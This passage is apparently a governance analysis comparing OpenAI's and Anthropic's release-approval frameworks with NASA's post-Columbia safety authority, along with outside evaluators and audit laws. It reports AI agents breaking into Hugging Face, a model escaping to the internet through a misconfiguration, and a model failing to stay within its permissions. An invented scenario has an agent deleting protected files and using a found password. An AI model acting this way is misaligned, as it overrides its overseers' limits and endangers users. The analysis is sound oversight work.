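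### Anthropic: two approvals and a trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the release decision to the chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer* (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy.

Their main document is the *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Company experts assess the risks of the models in use and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send the report, the internal criticism and their decision to the board and to the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which elects members of the board.

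NASA officials sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness for each launch, but Anthropic can release a new model between two Risk Reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed, the company must publish a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties also include approving relevant development and deployment decisions.

The policy seems to require both the chief executive and the RSO to agree, which would give the RSO a veto over risky releases and a stronger position than the SAG's. But it has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. It also doesn't say who appoints the RSO or who can remove them, and the veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the RSO.

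The RSO also has to carry out the policy, interpret it, and receive reports of violations. To limit this conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO, a board member must be one of the recipients.

The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. Both must approve the decision when a major role is played by a *marginal risk* argument, that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already create. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. A review can give the trust better information, but the power to request one doesn't let it hold a release.

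### The same questions for each company

"Not stated" in this table means that the company's framework leaves the point out. Internal rules may cover it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays and appraises the safety staff? | Not stated, but leadership appoints the SAG and resources the framework | Not stated, but the RSO oversees whether the work gets enough resources |
| Who owns the thresholds? | Leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG | The board, which consults the trust on changes proposed by the chief executive and the RSO |
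| Who may grant exceptions? | Leadership | The chief executive and the RSO, with the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Does a refusal bind anyone? | The SAG's does not, and the board's does | The RSO's apparently does, but the policy has no rule for a deadlock |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for significant new agents and for models at Critical | Yes, for internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones |
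| Does it record dissent? | OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning, but minority views are not stated | Internal criticism goes to the board and the trust, but a formal dissent procedure is not stated |

Neither framework gives the safety staff a budget that the company's leaders do not control. Judged by what the Columbia investigators asked for, this is the weakest point in both. NASA had a headquarters that could pay engineers with money from outside the shuttle program. An AI company may have only a few products and one chief executive responsible for all of them, so the board is probably the nearest equivalent to a neutral source of money.

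OpenAI has also moved the people who do the analysis. The Financial Times reported that it broke up its Preparedness team, which anticipated extreme risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to CTech. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." NASA made a similar trade-off in 2005, when it moved technical authority into its engineering departments. Safety staff who work beside the developers probably understand a model better and hear about problems sooner. But if those groups' managers also have to deliver the model, the SAG may get its facts from people who need the model to be approved.

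OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and still protect its model better than the competitor does. Anthropic's rule also requires approval from the board and the trust, which brings in people who did not make the original decision. A company could easily adopt both OpenAI's more specific conditions and Anthropic's approval requirement.

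Exceptions of this kind need close scrutiny because each release under them makes the next one easier to justify. If one company's weakly protected model counts as the baseline, a second company can add a little risk, and a third can then treat both as normal. NASA's engineers similarly judged foam strikes against the damage from earlier flights. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor slows this process, but it does not set a minimum level of protection.

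Internal use matters more for AI than it did for spacecraft, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company's rules for internal use are uneven. Its Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers internal models "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around human oversight.

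Anthropic can publish its analysis of an internal model up to 30 days after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Its next Risk Report must also review how the company decided to use the model in the meantime. This is useful for accountability, but by then the model may have been in use for weeks. An authority that can refuse only a public release would have no power over internal use during this period at either company.

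Google DeepMind has relied on councils more than on named officials. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level for misuse could go into general release only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. Google gave the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as examples. Read literally, this makes the council's agreement a condition of release, whereas OpenAI asks only for advice. The councils' power to block a release in practice depends on who appoints them and whether an executive can overrule them. Google has since revised the framework, so these roles and the answers to the other questions need checking against the current text.

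### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By 19 August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. OpenAI wanted to strengthen its safeguards and prepare a new version of its framework first, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

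The second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

These pauses were a sacrifice for a company racing its competitors, and they show that OpenAI will stop work for safety reasons. They are weaker evidence of who can make it stop, because the reports attribute them to the company as a whole. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a designee would have made the final decision in both cases. The SAG may have demanded the pauses, or leadership may have ordered them before the SAG met.

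The timing of the pauses also does not show whether an independent authority caused them. Both came after a model had reached systems it was not supposed to reach, when even a chief executive who cared only about the company's reputation had good reasons to stop. As with Starliner, it is easier to refuse once something has failed. A pause before any incident, based on a disputed test result, would be much better evidence of an independent authority.

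California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the number of incidents depends on what the state counts. But the lawsuit could uncover records of who objected to what, which outsiders otherwise rarely see.

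OpenAI has since made it easier to stop its models and harder to train them without a written case. Its Control Room system can cut off further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop command, without relying on the job's own shutdown code. How much this changes depends on who may give the command. A safety engineer on duty who can give it without asking the team whose work will stop has a real, if temporary, power to refuse, but if the command has to come from a research manager, the system only makes the manager's decision take effect faster.

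OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* of 28 September says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full *safety cases*, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as an "aspirational north star". Requiring such documentation would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI already does something similar with thresholds, having treated models as over one when it could not rule this out. But somebody still has to be able to reject a bad safety case, and the 2025 framework leaves that decision to the chief executive.

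### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. At the end of September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

This is the closest of the 2026 cases to a refused launch, because the evidence came from tests and the decision came before the public had the model. The known facts fit three explanations, all of which Appendix B allows. The SAG may have found the safeguards inadequate and leadership agreed, in which case the advisory system worked as OpenAI designed it. The board may have reversed leadership's decision to release the model, which would be strong evidence of an independent check. Or the chief executive may have decided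 that a release so soon after the September escape was unwise.

OpenAI was also in a good position to wait because it already had GPT-6 Astra. Shelving the next version did not leave it without a leading model, much as NASA could fall back on Dragon. A harder test would be a model that OpenAI needed to catch up with a competitor.

OpenAI has since moved on to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test of attacks that try to extract the model's private reasoning. The average success rate fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a large improvement, but on a different problem from the one that stopped GPT-6.1. For that problem, an outsider would want the failed test, the later model's result on the same test, and the names of the people who accepted the change.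 The outside assessors OpenAI named in November might be able to get some of this, though Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers consider the assessors' access narrow.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. The commitment was never completely rigid. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". But the commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

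Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced it. The capability thresholds now lead to two lists. One contains the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which apply only to models capable enough to automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

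- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as long as necessary, unless it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

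The obvious gap is when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is also when the pressure to release would be strongest. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but that gives the RSO nothing to enforce.

Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this had not yet happened. The argument is reasonable, and a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to change it openly beforehand. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, points out that the new Risk Reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even when it goes ahead.

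But the argument has the same weakness as Michael Griffin's case for launching Discovery in 2006. There will almost always be a competitor, so the argument favors going ahead almost every time. For a company in a close race, the policy does not set a level of risk above which competition is no longer a reason to go ahead.

The change also means that the RSO no longer has a fixed requirement to point to, and must persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits, including the benefit of keeping up with competitors. The shuttle's safety staff were in much the same position before 2003.

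Under the current policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, the chief executive could not have dropped the pledge alone, but would not have needed the trust's consent. The RSO, the official with the most to lose from a weaker requirement, would have helped propose it. It would be worth asking for any record of what the trust advised and whether any board member voted against the change.

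## Adapting the NASA arrangement to AI releases

Before 2003, NASA's safety staff had to persuade shuttle managers that a risk was too high. The CAIB wanted to take some of those decisions away from the managers. The argument for doing the same at AI companies has four steps:

1. Pressure to meet a launch date distorts judgments about risk.
2. The people who answer for the date should therefore not own the safety requirements.
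3. Others can object effectively only if they have money and standing that those people do not control.
4. AI developers work under similar pressure, so they should divide these powers too.

### How well the argument holds for AI

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a detailed case for something close to this. They rely on Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, not on Columbia or the reform that followed it. They think commercial competition and US-China rivalry have already shifted the burden of proof onto the people who want AI companies to be more careful.

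The pressure is obvious, but its effect on judgment is harder to show. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often the same pressures end in failure. They also concede that their evidence about AI companies, such as safety researchers' resignations and revised safety policies, would also fit companies that are simply learning.

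They suggest distinguishing a company that is learning from one whose standards are slipping by what prompts it to revise its policies. The first should respond to new safety information, and the second to moves by its competitors. Anthropic defended its February 2026 change with an argument about competitors, whereas OpenAI announced its rewrite that year after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two cases are too few to support a conclusion, and a company can always give a safety reason for a change it wanted anyway.

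The 737 MAX case supports the second step. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator that was supposed to check Boeing. AI companies similarly write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to halt a deployment, with no override for managers who are under pressure to ship. NASA's technical authorities have never had a final veto, and in 2006 the Administrator went ahead with a launch despite two no-go votes. NASA's history is therefore evidence for separating the powers, but it can't show how well a veto would work.

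The Challenger investigation found a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left short of people, independence and authority. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much better system, but safety staff had again been silent. After NASA protected the salaries of its technical authorities, they did object, in 2006 and again in 2009. But in all three disasters that Barkett's team studied, people had objected through the proper channels, and managers had followed procedure in overruling them. Funding and standing help staff speak up, but an AI company still has to decide what happens when they object to a release.

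Barkett and colleagues also question their own analogy because AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Some of these companies publish the warnings themselves. This knowledge is an advantage, but it may not be enough to prevent an accident, since NASA lost Columbia more than 16 years after the Challenger commission published its report.

### Where AI differs from spaceflight

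According to NASA (2013), a program decides what a mission should achieve, while the agency's institutional side uses "years of lessons learned" to decide which technical requirements apply. AI developers have few such lessons. Engineers could inspect the shuttle's seals and measure the erosion, but with an AI model it is often unclear whether strange behavior is a warning sign or normal operation. An authority over technical requirements for AI might therefore have very few to manage.

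The independent authority could instead control the rules for evidence, including which tests a model must take, what counts as passing, and what happens if the result is unclear. NASA's requirements were also less settled than they look. In 2006 the tank project worked to a debris limit that reflected what the factory could achieve rather than what the orbiter could survive. Barkett's team argues that the difficulty of measuring AI failures increases the danger, because people can't correct failures they can't see. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an independent official would judge better than a product manager. The difficulty of measurement seems the most serious difference between the two cases, and it makes control over unclear results more important than control over any particular numerical limit.

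A shuttle launch was irreversible within seconds. An AI company can release a model to 50 customers, watch what happens, and then expand access or withdraw it, though it can't recall a model once it has published the weights. Staging makes a refusal much less disruptive, since the authority can hold back one stage without stopping the others. But Barkett and colleagues warn that staging can reverse the burden of proof if each stage follows automatically unless somebody proves harm. They want positive evidence of safety before each stage.

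Staging a public release does not reduce the risks that arise before it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk suggested research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An authority with power only over public releases would have no power over the models companies withheld.

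Astronauts or their representatives must agree to a risk before NASA accepts it. The people an AI model might harm can't know in advance that they will be affected. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company could appoint an employee to argue for the public, but that employee cannot consent on behalf of strangers. Legal limits are a better substitute, because voters can at least replace the legislators who write them. Until such limits exist, a company has more reason than NASA to let its safety authority refuse, since nobody else involved in the decision represents the people at risk.

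The final decision at NASA belongs to the Administrator, a public official who answers to the White House and Congress, while at an AI company it belongs to a chief executive who answers to a board and investors and competes with other companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was commercially ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down.

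Public officials can give in to this kind of pressure too. NASA headquarters pressed to meet the Node 2 launch date, and managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) overruled their own engineers on the 737 MAX. But a public agency would not lose customers by refusing a release, and it could apply the same rule to every company. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for an agency that could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks, as the FAA does with aircraft. Until such an agency exists, the board is the nearest substitute, though it is weaker.

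The people who understand a new model best are usually those who built it, and Barkett and colleagues think the gap in understanding between them and outsiders widens every year. NASA's warrant holders had a similar problem. An AI company could lend some of its model developers to its safety authority for six months at a time, much as the NESC borrows experts from within NASA. But the developers would know they had to return to their old managers. Many may also own shares in the company, a conflict of interest that NASA's civil servants didn't have with the shuttle.

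### The design choices, in order

*Scope* comes first, because the authority can't use its other powers on decisions that never reach it. Its scope should include training runs in which a model can act on outside systems, internal use, limited release, general release, and any weakening of safeguards. It should exclude minor updates, because reviewing every one would create a backlog like the one the warrant holders faced before Discovery's flight in 2005. This exclusion will tempt teams to call a new model a minor update, so the authority should decide what counts as one.

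The next choice is who sets the thresholds a model has to pass. It would be safer for the authority to write the thresholds and test conditions, and for any relaxation to require the board's approval. Changing a threshold after the results arrive is a bad sign. There is a case for letting the company's leaders set the thresholds, because a threshold can determine whether a product exists, but then the people who want to release a model can change what it has to pass.

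The board should fund the authority for several years at a time. The funding should cover the analysts as well as the person who signs, which NASA's 2005 redesign did not do. An AI company also has to reserve computing power for the authority's tests. If the authority must ask the product team for chips, the team can delay a test by being busy. The company can check for such delays by comparing how long safety tests and product work wait for computing power.

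The board should also control the appointment and removal of the authority's officials. A fixed term of several years protects an official who makes enemies, and a written reason for any early removal gives other staff some way to check whether dissent was the cause. The chief executive should be able to comment on candidates, because the authority needs to work with the product teams every day. But if managers can reject anyone they expect to be difficult, the officials appointed will probably be less willing to challenge them.

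The *effect of a refusal* can range from advice to a final veto. A good middle course is to have a refusal stop the disputed step until someone hears an appeal. This gives the safety side time to make its case without letting one cautious official end a product. Before then, the company should be allowed to proceed "at risk", as NASA permits, only with work it can fully undo.

The *route of appeal* should lead to directors who took no part in setting the release date, so that objectors don't have to appeal, as NASA's did in 2006, to someone who has already taken a side. The directors should hear the technical case before the commercial one, decide within a few days, and give written reasons to the person they overrule. Repeated reversals may mean that the thresholds are too strict, or that people are using appeals to get around them.

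### Three kinds of outside check

The last choice is who checks the arrangement from outside. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who can get access without the developer's cooperation, are paid by someone other than the developer, and publish their own findings. Three arrangements from 2026 each meet part of this standard.

| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | White House accord | Illinois audit law |
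|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A team from the nonprofit METR, chosen by Anthropic | An outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee | A third party that the developer hires |
| What they check | Safety practices, incidents, models and the training process | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework |
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal duty, starting in 2028 |
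| Who sees the results | The public, apart from narrow redactions | The board committee | The public and the state, with redactions |
| Power to hold a release | Not among the evaluators' stated tasks | None stated for the auditor, but the committee must see that problems are fixed | None, because the auditor produces a report |

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators. They would have "employee-like access" and work inside the company continuously, as some banking supervisors do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company did what it claimed. OpenAI promised to follow.

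On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started receiving this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, still needs approval to publish.

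This arrangement is much closer to NASA's standing safety panel than to an annual audit, because the evaluators can hear about a dispute while it is still open. METR also has its own funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But Anthropic chose METR and granted the access, and could presumably choose another evaluator. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks the labs have not delivered the full access they promised, because they also have intellectual property to protect.

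METR asked for private interviews with staff. NASA's experience suggests that this request deserves priority, because investigators' interviews about Starliner revealed problems that the safety panel had not seen in formal reviews.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies in less detail. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that six companies signed voluntarily, and notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the outside reviewer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing.

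The committee is the most promising part for building a technical authority. It could set the authority's budget, appoint its head and hear appeals, although the companies have not promised any of this. Without these powers, the committee might learn about a disputed release only from a report written months later.

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

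The audit's main weakness is that the developer writes the framework it has to follow. The tank project met its debris limit in much the same way. thezvi notes that Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own separate policy. If the company did the same in Illinois, the auditor could spend most of the year checking the less important document.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. A good auditor could use this clause to ask who may refuse a release, who pays that person, and what happened after the last refusal. The Illinois General Assembly also requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

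Auditors have until 2028 to develop the expertise they need, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A federal law might go further. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include both audits and embedded evaluators. thezvi supports the idea but worries that neither tests nor audits will have any "teeth". None of the three existing checks can replace an internal authority that can refuse a release, but each could reveal whether a company has one.

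### A hypothetical release with a competitor a week away

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that does office work on its customers' computers. It plans to release the agent next Monday, the day before a competitor launches a similar product. The company's safety framework allows an agent's general release only if the agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. This example and its figures are invented.

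In a test of 2,000 tasks, the agent once deleted files it had been told to leave alone. In three other tasks, it found a password in a document and used it to finish the job. Its instructions neither allowed nor forbade using the password. The product team considers this resourceful, while the safety team considers it a violation.

| | Product team's count | Safety team's count |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 2,000 tasks | 1 | 4 |
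| Rate | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |
| Expected per day on general release (1,000,000 tasks) | 500 | 2,000 |
| Expected per day on limited release (10,000 tasks) | 5 | 20 |

The test is too small to settle the question on either count. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, about 41 percent of such tests would show one violation or none, and about 14 percent would show four or more. A test of 20,000 tasks would be much better, because an agent exactly at the limit would have 12 or fewer violations only about 4 percent of the time, while an agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would do so about 79 percent of the time. But this test would take two weeks, and someone would first have to decide whether using a found password counts as a violation.

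Under an advisory design, a safety committee recommends waiting for the longer test. The chief executive has to weigh that advice against the competitor's launch and the annual contracts that several large customers are about to sign. The product team promises to monitor the agent closely and withdraw it if anything goes wrong. The chief executive releases the agent on Monday and records the committee's advice.

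The decision may turn out well. It was quick, one person is clearly responsible for it, and the chief executive may be right that the passwords did no harm. But the company has decided, almost by accident, that using a found password is acceptable. The team building the next agent can point to this one as a precedent, as shuttle engineers pointed to earlier foam strikes. Because the committee's advice doesn't affect the release date, the product team has little reason to bring the committee its next unclear result earlier.

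**Under a binding design**, the company's safety authority controls the limit and has decided in writing beforehand that disputed events count as violations until it rules otherwise. The agent therefore fails, and the authority refuses general release. It allows a limited release on Monday to customers who agree to keep passwords out of the agent's reach. The company can still announce the product before its competitor does, and at 10,000 tasks a day, it faces a hundredth of the exposure of a general release.

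The chief executive appeals to three directors who had no part in choosing the date, and they have until Friday to decide. They hear both teams explain the test before they hear about the competitor and the contracts. An embedded evaluator sees the same file. The directors may still approve general release, but they have to explain in writing why the competitor's launch justifies the extra risk. If they uphold the refusal, the longer test begins with the passwords counted as violations, and the product team uses the two weeks to teach the agent to ask before using a password.

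This design has drawbacks. The company could lose the contracts over behavior that might have been harmless. If the authority refuses several products that later prove safe, managers may start to narrow the tests or stop recording odd behavior. The company should therefore review unnecessary refusals as well as bad releases. If the competitor is less careful, the delay also sends some customers to a riskier product. The directors can consider that, but it should not affect whether the agent passed.

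The binding design is better here, mainly because the refusal is narrow and the missing evidence should arrive in only two weeks. The binding design would be harder to defend if the authority could only block the whole release, or if nobody knew what test would change its mind. Under either design, the company could have avoided much of the dispute by deciding before the test whether an agent may use a password it happens to find.
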